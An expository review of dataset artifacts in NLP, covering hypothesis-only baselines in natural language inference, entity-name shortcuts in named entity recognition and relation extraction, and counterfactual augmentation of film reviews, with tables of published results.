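The best-known partial-input results come from natural language inference. For SNLI, a Stanford dataset of more than half a million pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MNLI, which covers more genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

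Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural classifier. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset generated automatically from another task, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a model given both sentences (80.6%).

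The cues came from the SNLI workers' habits. To write a sentence that was certainly true, they often made the caption more general, so "animal", "outdoors" and "at least" are typical of entailment. To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail, such as "to catch a stick", "tall" or "favorite". To write a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or described an incompatible activity such as sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the example in the instructions, which turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets "sitting on a couch". Length was also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

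Language models show similar but stronger patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples, mostly to contradict a caption about something else. As in the pharmacy example, newly written text still revealed its intended label.

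### What a partial-input baseline can prove

Like mutual information, a high partial-input score describes the dataset, not what a model given both parts relies on. To investigate this reliance, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop suggests that the model used the cues, though the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. Yet 72.7% is far above guessing, so the model must have learned something from the premises.

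Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-based one had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and edited the premise by hand until a different label was correct. For example, for the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field to one about a girl riding an ox through the Sahara. A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer after the edit, so it mislabels every edited example whose original it had labelled correctly.

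RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with both sentences, was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, but on 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. Its average accuracy over all six was 73%, compared with 91% on the original test set. The model clearly used the premise, but the wording of the hypothesis probably still affected some answers, especially where it contained the extra details typical of neutral examples. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a partial-input baseline is a warning that a full model might be ignoring part of its input, but that a separate test is needed to show that it is.

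Deleting the premise is a poor substitute for editing it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models trained on both sentences and removed the premise at test time. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy fell to 35.5%, about the same as always choosing the most common label, although a classifier trained on hypotheses alone gets more than half right. So BERT needed a premise to work normally. But an example without one is unlike its training data, so the result doesn't show how much BERT relied on the hypothesis when both sentences were present.

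A model can also score well on partial input without relying on crude cues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice tests without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the question. When they attempted a reconstruction on the science set, it matched the real question in 83% of the responses with correct answers and 9% of those with wrong answers. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but an able model can evidently infer some of the missing input.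 For these models, a high partial-input score is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty dataset than it was for the word-based classifiers of 2018.

A low score can mislead as well. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which neither sentence predicts the label but the two together give it away. They put a code word, A, C or E, in the premise and another, B, D or F, in the hypothesis:

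| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the dataset consists only of these nine combinations, a classifier that sees one code word is right a third of the time, the same as chance. A classifier that sees both can always get the label right by looking it up in the table, without understanding a sentence. Each code word alone has 0 bits of mutual information with the label, while the pair has all 1.58 bits.

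Feng and colleagues looked for a natural cue of this kind in SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only BERT the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For instance, when the added noun was "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction without reading what the premise said the boy was doing. The guess was reasonable because people in captions who face a camera are usually smiling.

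### Keeping the hypothesis and editing the premise

Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the easy examples from a dataset can create new cues. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this for SNLI by keeping suspect hypotheses and having a language model edit their premises.

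The method starts by finding two-word phrases that indicate a label. A phrase w gets a score for label l of

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)]

The first factor is higher for common phrases, and the second is higher for phrases that occur mostly with one label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores about 8. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of its uses are in contradictions, so it scores about 2.

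GPT-5 mini then changed as few words as possible in the premise to make a different label correct. One premise described two boys on a trampoline, and its hypothesis was "The boys are outside". Adding "inside" to the premise changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Two language models checked each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted.

If a hypothesis occurs once as a contradiction and once as an entailment, a classifier cannot predict the label from the hypothesis alone, just as it could not from the product sentences that occurred with both labels. If it relies only on the hypothesis and gives contradiction a probability of 0.99 and entailment 0.01, its losses on the two examples are 0.01 and 4.61, an average of 2.31. The lowest average loss it can reach this way is 0.69, by giving each label 0.5, so it has to use the premise to do better.

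With three labels, a hypothesis has to occur equally often with all three to stop being a cue. Román Jaimes paired each hypothesis with only two. Entailments became contradictions, contradictions became entailments, and neutral examples became one or the other, but no example became neutral. "Nobody is" therefore still never occurs in neutral examples. "Tall human" originally occurred only in neutral examples, and half of the examples containing it are still neutral, compared with a sixth of the whole set. If each phrase originally determined the label, the edits reduce the information it gives about the label from 1.58 bits to 0.32. Adding one edited premise for each of the other two labels would have reduced it to zero.

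The hypothesis-only baseline scored 49.3% on the paired test examples, which is almost the maximum possible. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can be right on at most one example in each pair, so it cannot score more than 50%. Román Jaimes instead describes the result as close to the 41.7% from always choosing the most common label.

Román Jaimes took ELECTRA-Small, a small language model already trained on SNLI, and trained it further in two ways. The first used only the 29,262 paired examples, half original and half edited. The second mixed these with an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, resampled for each pass through the data. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model labelled both examples correctly.

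| Training | Original SNLI | Paired examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Continued on pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Continued on pairs and SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The model got exactly one example right in about 36% of the pairs before the repair and about 19% afterwards. Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the drop on the original SNLI data from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the larger drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Two other causes probably contributed. The cues that the pairs discourage still help predict labels in the original data, and the pairs contain half as many neutral examples as SNLI, which could have made the model choose that label too rarely.

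The gain in consistency may overstate the improvement, because the same procedure produced the edited premises for training and testing. If those premises have a recognisable style, a classifier could learn to take the label that the hypothesis suggests and swap entailment and contradiction whenever the premise looks edited. This rule would solve every pair made from an entailment or a contradiction without comparing the two sentences. As with Feng and colleagues' code words, a premise-only baseline would miss it, because a classifier that could tell only whether a premise was edited would score 41.7%, the same as always choosing the most common label. There is no direct evidence that ELECTRA-Small learned this rule, and premises edited by hand, like those of Srikanth and Rudinger, would be a good test.

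### Whether large language models use the target

Language models that follow instructions can detect stance without training on a stance dataset, so they have less opportunity to learn its cues. In Li and Scarton's study of rumours, the score of one such model, based on LLaMA, rose from 0.256 with the reply alone to 0.419 when the source tweet was added, whereas BERTweet's fell. But among replies that depended on the source, the model got better at finding denials (from 0 to 0.234) and worse at finding support (from 0.390 to 0.326).

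Recent models do much better on stance overall. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations, in which a reply's stance can depend on earlier turns. GPT-5.6 had a macro-F1 of 73.6 out of 100, while Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model trained on the dataset, had 60.9. Only 35 of GPT-5.6's roughly 655 errors confused "favour" with "against". Jev, a model specialised in choosing from fixed options, confused them 373 times. A model that judged only a reply's tone would often make this error, since a hostile reply to a critic of the target may support the target. The rarity of this error in GPT-5.6's results therefore suggests that it related the reply to the target, although the experiment did not isolate the target's effect.

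Models still make errors in linking the text to the target. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, rated how much inference each example required, based on seven features such as whether the text names the target and whether it is sarcastic. GPT-4o mini was right on 85.8% of the SemEval tweets in one of the easiest groups and 37.5% of those in the hardest, where it answered "none" 75.0% of the time. A model that ignored the target would be less likely to answer "none" because the text does not mention it. But the hardest tweets are also more ambiguous, which could also lead to more answers of "none". Fifteen methods, including reasoning prompts, retrieval and debate between models, often just replaced wrongly assigned stances with wrong answers of "none".

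Changing the target can also correctly reverse a model's answer. Akash, Fahmy and Trabelsi (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?*, had language models work out the target as well as the stance. For a text whose listed target was "permit to carry gun", GPT-4o chose "gun control", and its stance was the opposite of the one in the dataset. But *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that background information in the prompt, such as text from Wikipedia, can bias a model towards the stance that information expresses. A stricter test of whether a model uses the target would keep the text and any background fixed, pair them with targets that require different answers, and count how often the model gets every answer right.

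## Names and the sentences around them

Named entity recognition and relation extraction turn text into database entries. In named entity recognition, a model finds the words that name something and gives each name a type. In "Shakespeare was born and raised in Warwickshire", it should mark "Shakespeare" as a person and "Warwickshire" as a location. In relation extraction, a model gets a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list. For "SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk", it should pick "founded by".

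These models judge names, but the evidence is often in the context. The words "was founded by" express the same relation whichever company and person the sentence mentions. A model that has memorised the pair "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk" can give the right answer without using the context, but it may also wrongly find that relation in a sentence about Musk taking questions at a SpaceX press conference. Relying on the names instead of the context is the reverse of the shortcut in the depression interviews. Augmentation that rewrites the context and keeps the names may therefore leave this shortcut in place or even strengthen it.

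### Hiding the names or the sentence

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, trained relation-extraction models on three versions of the same data. The first had complete sentences, the second replaced both names with neutral markers, and the third kept only the names. A companion review, *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2020), applied the same test to a partly different set of datasets.

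| Dataset | Source | Names and context | Context only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | Peng and colleagues | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| TACRED | Han and colleagues | 66.6 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| SemEval 2010 | Peng and colleagues | 87.1 | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| ChemProt | Peng and colleagues | 79.2 | 77.7 | 46.3 |
| Wiki80 | Peng and colleagues | 91.3 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| Wiki80 | Han and colleagues | 86.1 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
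| NYT-10 | Han and colleagues | 34.9 | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| Wiki-Distant | Han and colleagues | 22.2 | 14.5 | 17.3 |

(Scores are out of 100. They are accuracy for Wiki80, the area under the precision-recall curve for NYT-10 and Wiki-Distant, and F1 for the rest. The model is BERT except on NYT-10 and Wiki-Distant.)

In TACRED, 79.5% of the examples are labeled "no relation". F1 counts only the actual relations, so a model that always answered "no relation" would score zero. BERT scores 46.6 from the names alone, so the names must contain information about the relation.

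Names alone did better than masked sentences in two of the review's tests. Han and colleagues conclude that entity names sometimes contribute more than the text, but the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues found the opposite order on Wiki80 with the same type of model. On Wiki-Distant, the labels come from the names. Its developers looked up pairs of names in the database Wikidata and gave every sentence mentioning both the relation recorded there. This method can label "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft" as "founder", so a model that reads the sentence correctly may get a lower score.

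Much of what a name contributes is its type, which is legitimate evidence because a date cannot be somebody's employer. When Peng and colleagues replaced the names in TACRED with types such as "person" and "date", BERT scored 68.6, about the same as with the names. Without the sentences, BERT scored 27.7 with types and 46.6 with names, so the names also carried information specific to the dataset. One test sentence said a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT labeled the state as her residence, the only relation that "Washington" occurred with in the training data.

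Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. In 42% of them, the sentence expressed the relation clearly but the model missed it, which suggests that it had been relying on the names. In another 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation without the names. The remaining 27% had become ambiguous, for example because a hidden place could be a city or a country. Hiding the names therefore removes both a shortcut and information needed to identify some relations.

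### Replacing the names at test time

A names-only score measures a property of the dataset, as hypothesis-only scores do for natural language inference. Changing the names in a complete sentence is a better test of what a trained model uses. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, did this for TACRED with a procedure called ENTRE. It replaces the names of people and organisations with random names of the same type, drawn from 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. By contrast, the original test set has only 420 different subject names across its 15,509 examples, and the company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 of them.

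The F1 of LUKE, a language model with special representations for entities, fell 38%, from 72.7 to 45.0. (The paper gives the drop as 44%, which does not match its scores.) The F1 of IRE, another strong model, fell 34%, from 74.6 to 49.3.

These results are close to a worst case, because ENTRE kept trying new names, up to 200 times, until the model gave a wrong answer. If a random name misleads a model once in 500 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 names misleads it is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or 33%. A model can therefore handle nearly every new name correctly and still show a large drop in performance under ENTRE.

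Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, also replaced names with others of the same type from Wikipedia and found much smaller falls:

| Dataset | LUKE, original names | LUKE, new names | RoBERTa, original names | RoBERTa, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (general) | 71.1 | 63.8 | 70.8 | 61.5 |
| REFinD (finance) | 75.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
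| BioRED (biomedicine) | 56.9 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 47.9 |

They do not report searching for names that make the model fail, which probably explains most of the difference on TACRED. The fall of 7 to 9 points there is a more realistic estimate of how much performance drops on new names. The small falls on REFinD show that reliance on names varies considerably between datasets.

### Why models learn the names first

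Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, trace the problem in named entity recognition to the relative difficulty of names and contexts. They measured difficulty with a variant of mutual information that counts only what a given kind of model, V, can learn to use:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best model of this kind assigns to the correct label given X. H_V(Y|∅) is the same average for a model given no input. The difference is the number of bits the model gains from X.

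Ma and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on names alone and another on sentences with the name masked. In all six datasets, BERT got more information about the type from the name than from the context, and in most of them the name gave more than one bit.

The same calculation can show whether the name or the context is more helpful in a single example. One sentence mentions a person called "Mr. Apple". With the context alone, BERT gave "person" about three times the probability it gave with no input. With "Apple" alone, it gave about a hundredth of that probability. The context is clearly more helpful than the name in only 8% of the examples in CoNLL 2003, a standard collection of news text. The name is clearly more helpful in 14%, and the two are about equally informative in the other 78%.

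Ma and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of example by training BERT on 1,000 random examples and then adding 1,000 of that kind. They tested it on the ordinary test set, on names absent from the training data, and on names that can have more than one type.

| Training examples from CoNLL 2003 | Ordinary test | New names | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 87.2 | 64.3 | 40.7 |
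| + 1,000 with the name more informative | 87.6 | 63.8 | 40.9 |
| + 1,000 with both equally informative | 87.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| + 1,000 with the context more informative | 87.5 | 68.0 | 44.9 |

The three additions gave nearly the same results on the ordinary test. On new names, only the examples with a more informative context helped. Examples with two equally good cues did not, although their contexts were informative enough to learn from. This fits the gradient starvation account, in which an easy cue keeps the model from learning others. On a second dataset, ACE 2005, the additions ranked in the same order on both harder tests, but the differences were smaller.

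Repetition of names may add to the problem. In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) replaced every mention in ACE 2005 with a random phrase, so that its form no longer indicated its type. In one version, the same mention always became the same phrase, so that "Putin" might become "the united" throughout, while in the other, each occurrence got a new phrase. BERT's F1 fell from 81.8 on the original data to 62.3 with consistent phrases and 51.6 with new ones. With consistent phrases, the model found 76.3% of the mentions it had seen in training and 46.7% of unseen mentions, so it had memorised many meaningless phrases.

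On phrases absent from the training data, the model trained on consistent phrases has an F1 of about 42, and the model trained on a new phrase each time has an F1 of about 52, calculated from the published precision and recall. Lin and colleagues conclude that repeated names discourage a model from learning the context. However, the two scores cover different mentions, which weakens the comparison. The 42 covers only the rarer mentions that did not recur. In the second version almost every test phrase was new, so the 52 also includes replacements for common mentions such as "he", whose contexts may be easier to recognise.

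The experiment also shows that names contain useful general patterns. Many locations end in "Street" or "Road", and most people's names combine a first and a last name. A model that learns these patterns, instead of storing a list of known names, can recognise names it has never seen. Augmentation should preserve the patterns while making a memorised list less useful.

### Item swap

Item swap is the simplest way to make a memorised list less useful. In *Counterfactual Generator*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced names in training sentences with others of the same type from elsewhere in the training data. They discarded any new sentence in which a model trained on the original sentences failed to recognise the new name. With 200 training sentences, the swaps raised BERT's F1 from 57.1 to 68.3 on Chinese clinical records, from 67.9 to 72.6 on a second medical dataset and from 43.8 to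 48.5 on general text with ten types of name.

These gains did not come from greater reliance on context. Zeng and colleagues blanked out either the names or the context at test time and compared how much performance dropped. Before augmentation, blanking the context lowered BERT's score on the clinical records by 21 points, and blanking the names lowered it by 71. After augmentation, names became relatively more important in most of their experiments. This test exaggerates the role of names, since the model has to find a name that is no longer there, but the shift towards names is still informative. The swaps appear to have taught the models more about what names look like. The check may have contributed, because it kept only names that a model already recognised.

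Ma and colleagues did the reverse and chose names that were difficult for BERT. They compared this with replacing contexts. In one version of the training data, they replaced 40% of the names, swapping easy names for difficult ones. In another, they replaced 40% of the contexts, swapping uninformative contexts for informative ones from the same dataset. Neither change made the dataset larger.

| BERT's training data | CoNLL: ordinary | CoNLL: new names | CoNLL: ambiguous names | ACE: ordinary | ACE: new names | ACE: ambiguous names |
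|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 44.8 |
| Difficult names | 90.4 | 77.3 | 48.1 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 48.4 |
| Informative contexts | 89.7 | 78.4 | 55.7 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 47.8 |

Both changes helped with new and ambiguous names but slightly lowered scores on the ordinary test. Informative contexts were much better for ambiguous names in CoNLL and slightly worse in ACE, and the larger model RoBERTa showed the same pattern. The replacement contexts were existing sentences, so the data contained fewer different contexts than before, and the benefit must have come from how clearly the contexts indicated the name's type. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that a pretrained model does not need an enormous amount of data to learn the contexts in which names occur.

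In relation extraction, item swap has a poorer record. Mensah and colleagues tested a method based on entity substitution. On new names, it scored 0.3 to 5.1 points below the unmodified model for both LUKE and RoBERTa on all three datasets. Masking the names also lowered the scores on new names in every case. Their own method mixes each name's vector in equal parts with a random vector from a learned distribution, which keeps part of the name's information but makes the exact name a less reliable cue. With LUKE, this raised F1 on new names from 63.8 to 66.5 on TACRED and from 51.8 to 58.7 on BioRED.

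### Rewriting the sentence around a fixed name

Paraphrasing, the opposite of item swap, changes the sentence and keeps the name. In *When and how to paraphrase for named entity recognition?*, Sharma, Joshi and colleagues (2023) had six systems produce up to four paraphrases of each training sentence. One system translated the sentence into German and back, and another was a model called Pegasus. The other four used a small and a large version of GPT-3, each with two prompts. One prompt asked only for a paraphrase, while the other also asked GPT-3 to keep the labels that marked the names.

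The large GPT-3 with the label-keeping prompt gave the best results overall. Its paraphrases helped most when labelled text was scarce. With 1% of the OntoNotes training data, adding four paraphrases per sentence raised F1 from 56 to 68. With 25% of the data, F1 was 84 without paraphrases and 83 with them.

The researchers then tested the models on names absent from the training data. Most of the paraphrasing systems made the models more likely to memorise names, possibly because of how the researchers labelled the paraphrases. They searched each one for exact copies of the names in the original sentence. A sentence with four successful paraphrases therefore gives a model five examples of the same name with the same type, and the model can get all five right by remembering the name, however much the wording varies.

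The large GPT-3 with the label-keeping prompt was the exception. Models trained on its paraphrases did best on new names, and memorisation decreased as the researchers added more paraphrases. Better labelling may be part of the reason. A search for exact copies still finds the name if a paraphrase changes "The Altruists" to "the Altruists band", but it would miss a shortened or respelled version. The altered name would then be labelled as ordinary text in the training data, which rewards a model for recognising only the exact form it has memorised. GPT-3's own labels could cover such variants.

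Sharma and colleagues also used GPT-3 to replace names in the paraphrases, which improved results further on some datasets. Researchers still use paraphrasing for named entity recognition with few labelled examples, as in *PANER* (Rengarajan, Yan and Wang, 2025).

### Generating a sentence from a list of names

A third design can change the names and the sentence together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Entity-to-Text based Data Augmentation for various Named Entity Recognition Tasks*, extracted the list of names from each training sentence, then added, deleted, replaced or reordered names. They trained the language model T5 to write a sentence from such a list, and discarded any generated sentence that did not contain the listed names. Their method, EnTDA, also favours varied wording.

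They compared it with item swap and with sentences generated from unchanged lists. These are the average gains in F1 over the five datasets on which they tested all three designs, for two recognition models:

| Augmentation | Names | Sentence | Gain, first model | Gain, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item swap | Changed | Kept | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Generation from the original list | Kept | New | 0.30 | 0.42 |
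| Generation from an altered list | Changed | New | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Changing both the names and the sentences around them worked best, and the advantage was larger when data were scarce. With 10% of the CoNLL training data, item swap raised the first model's F1 from 86.8 to 87.3, while generation from altered lists raised it to 90.2.

New names are probably not the main reason for this advantage. Across all eight datasets in the main comparison, reordering the list gave the first model a gain of 0.73 points and deleting a name gave 0.71, almost the same as the 0.75 from using all four changes. Neither operation introduces a new name. T5 had learned to write from the original lists paired with their original sentences, so an unchanged list probably led it to write something close to the original. Any change to the list would have forced it to write a more different sentence. These results support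 varying the contexts, but they come from ordinary tests, which do not show whether a model has memorised the names.

### Choosing which part to vary

In the product example, the safest way to regenerate whole contexts was to write each one without knowing the label. In named entity recognition, this can remove evidence of the entity's type from the context. A sentence such as "They talked about ___ all evening" fits a person, a city or a film. If the training data consist of such sentences, a model has to rely on the name alone to determine the type. The result is worse in relation extraction, because an example that places two names in a sentence written without knowledge of their relation will often have the wrong label.

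A writer who knows the label can avoid this problem by making it clear from the context, but the name remains a shortcut if it always occurs with that label. From five new sentences about Michael Jordan, however informative, a model still learns that "Jordan" is a person. The data also need sentences in which "Jordan" is a country. For relations, the data need sentences in which the same two names have a different relation or none, such as one in which Bill Gates founds Microsoft and another in which he retires from it. Varying the context around a name follows the same principle as pairing a hypothesis with premises that require different labels, but none of the experiments above isolates the effect of doing this for names.

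Peng and colleagues provide some evidence for varying the names along with the sentence. They compared two ways of preparing BERT for relation extraction, both of which hid 70% of the names. An earlier method, Matching the Blanks, teaches the model to recognise pairs of sentences that mention the same two names. Their own method uses pairs of sentences whose names have the same relation in Wikidata, so the names as well as the wording can differ. After further training on 1% of the TACRED training data, ordinary BERT had an F1 of 21.1, compared with 30.4 for BERT prepared with Matching the Blanks and 48.5 for BERT prepared with the new method. Part of this advantage must come from the Wikidata relations, which the earlier method did not have. With all the training data, the three scores were 68.3, 69.1 and 69.5.

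## Film reviews: small edits compared with fuller rewriting

In a film review, the target item is the reviewer's opinion, which may run through many sentences, rather than a marked name that can be replaced. The context includes the genre, the actors and the plot. If a dataset has more negative reviews of horror films than positive ones, "horror" becomes a label cue, even though a reviewer may like or dislike a film of any genre. Researchers have tried to break such cues both by changing as little of a review as possible and by writing a largely new review about the same things.

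### Reversing a review by hand

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit about 2,400 IMDb film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label became correct. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One edit changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, and left the rest of the passage the same. Each edit took about five minutes and earned the worker 65 cents. Researchers call a training set that combines originals with such edits counterfactually augmented data.

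Each edited copy has the opposite label from its original, so a word the editors leave alone becomes equally common under both labels. Suppose "horror" occurs in 30 negative and 10 positive reviews. The edited copies add 30 positive and 10 negative ones, for 40 of each, and "horror" no longer predicts the label. "Worst" still does, because editors tend to remove it when they make a negative review positive. Linear classifiers trained only on the originals used "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. After training on both versions, they no longer relied on either word.

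Kaushik and colleagues tested each classifier on original and edited reviews:

| Training reviews | SVM: original | SVM: edited | LSTM: original | LSTM: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
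| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

(SVM stands for support vector machine. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.)

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. The edited reviews are a hard test because every cue the editors left alone now points to the wrong label, as in the reversed test sets in the experiments with planted words. Doubling the number of originals barely helped, so the improvement from the edits did not come from having more data. On the original test reviews, the SVM scored 1.4 points lower and BERT 1.7 points lower when trained on the mixed set than when trained on the same number of originals.

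Some of a model's accuracy on edited reviews could come from detecting that they were edited. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the edited premises in natural language inference, a model could combine this with another cue, for example by learning that "horror" goes with a negative label in original reviews and a positive label in edited ones.

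Unedited text is a better test. BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and edited film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Trained on 3,400 original reviews alone, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%. Across five types of classifier and these three datasets, the mixed training set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Replacing opinion words with antonyms

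Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated the edits. Their program trains a word-based classifier and collects the words with large weights. For each word, it looks for two texts with opposite labels that are almost identical apart from that word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the remaining words are similar enough, the program treats the word as determining the sentiment. It then replaces all such words in the training texts with antonyms and reverses the labels. On the IMDb data, it selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27.

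Wang and Culotta also tried longer lists of words chosen by people, with 282 words for IMDb and 264 for a set of Kindle book reviews. They tested logistic regression on ordinary texts and on texts edited by hand:

| Added to the original training data | IMDb: ordinary | IMDb: edited by hand | Kindle: ordinary | Kindle: edited by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
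| Antonyms, words selected by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Antonyms, words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Reviews edited by hand | 81.8% | 86.9% | not available | not available |

On edited IMDb reviews, the longer list came close to the result from hand editing. The changes in the classifier's weights fit the explanation above. "Free" had a weight of −1.41 because it often occurred in complaints about free books, and the antonym edits moved it to −0.92. The weight of "awesome" rose from 0.58 to 1.84. Separately, Wang and Culotta cut the augmented training data to the size of the original, which changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

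The automatic edits lowered accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews by 4 to 7 points. Wang and Culotta attribute such losses to weakened cues that still work in the original test set. However, hand edits weaken the same cues and did not lower accuracy here, so incorrect labels are probably a larger cause. A long negative review may stay mostly negative after the program replaces two opinion words, but the program still labels it positive.

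### When edits remove a bias

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out the conditions under which editing stops a word from predicting the label. They argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should predict the label, not even "amazing", because a word's effect depends on the rest of the text.

Their analysis uses two probabilities for each word i. The first, eᵢ, is the probability that an edited text containing the word did not contain it before. The second, sᵢ, is the probability that the label of an edited text containing the word has changed. Let bᵢ be the word's original bias, meaning the share of texts containing it that have a given label, minus one half. Their result can then take the form

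bias after editing = bᵢ(1 − eᵢ)(1 − 2sᵢ)

This is zero under any of three conditions:

- bᵢ = 0, so there was no bias to remove.
- eᵢ = 1, so every edited text that contains the word lacked it before. Editors would have to take each word out of the texts that had it and put it into those that did not, which would produce nonsense.
- sᵢ = ½, so the edits reverse the label half the time.

Only the last condition is practical. Take the 40 reviews that contain "horror", and suppose that the editors never add or remove that word:

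| Reviews containing "horror" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 30 | 10 |
| Edited, half of each label reversed | 20 | 20 |
| Edited, every label reversed | 10 | 30 |
| Originals plus edits with half reversed | 50 | 30 |
| Originals plus edits with every label reversed | 40 | 40 |

When half of the labels change, 15 negative reviews become positive and 5 positive ones become negative, so the edited set is balanced. When every label changes, the bias is as strong as before but in the opposite direction. However, the theory covers only the edited texts. If developers also keep the originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did, reversing every label balances the combined set, while reversing half leaves some of the bias.

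Gardner and colleagues compared the theory with two sets of expert edits and found that both fit the formula. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the median sᵢ was 0.43, and almost no words had a detectable bias after editing. In a set of IMDb reviews, every edit had reversed the label, and the words' biases looked about as strong as before.

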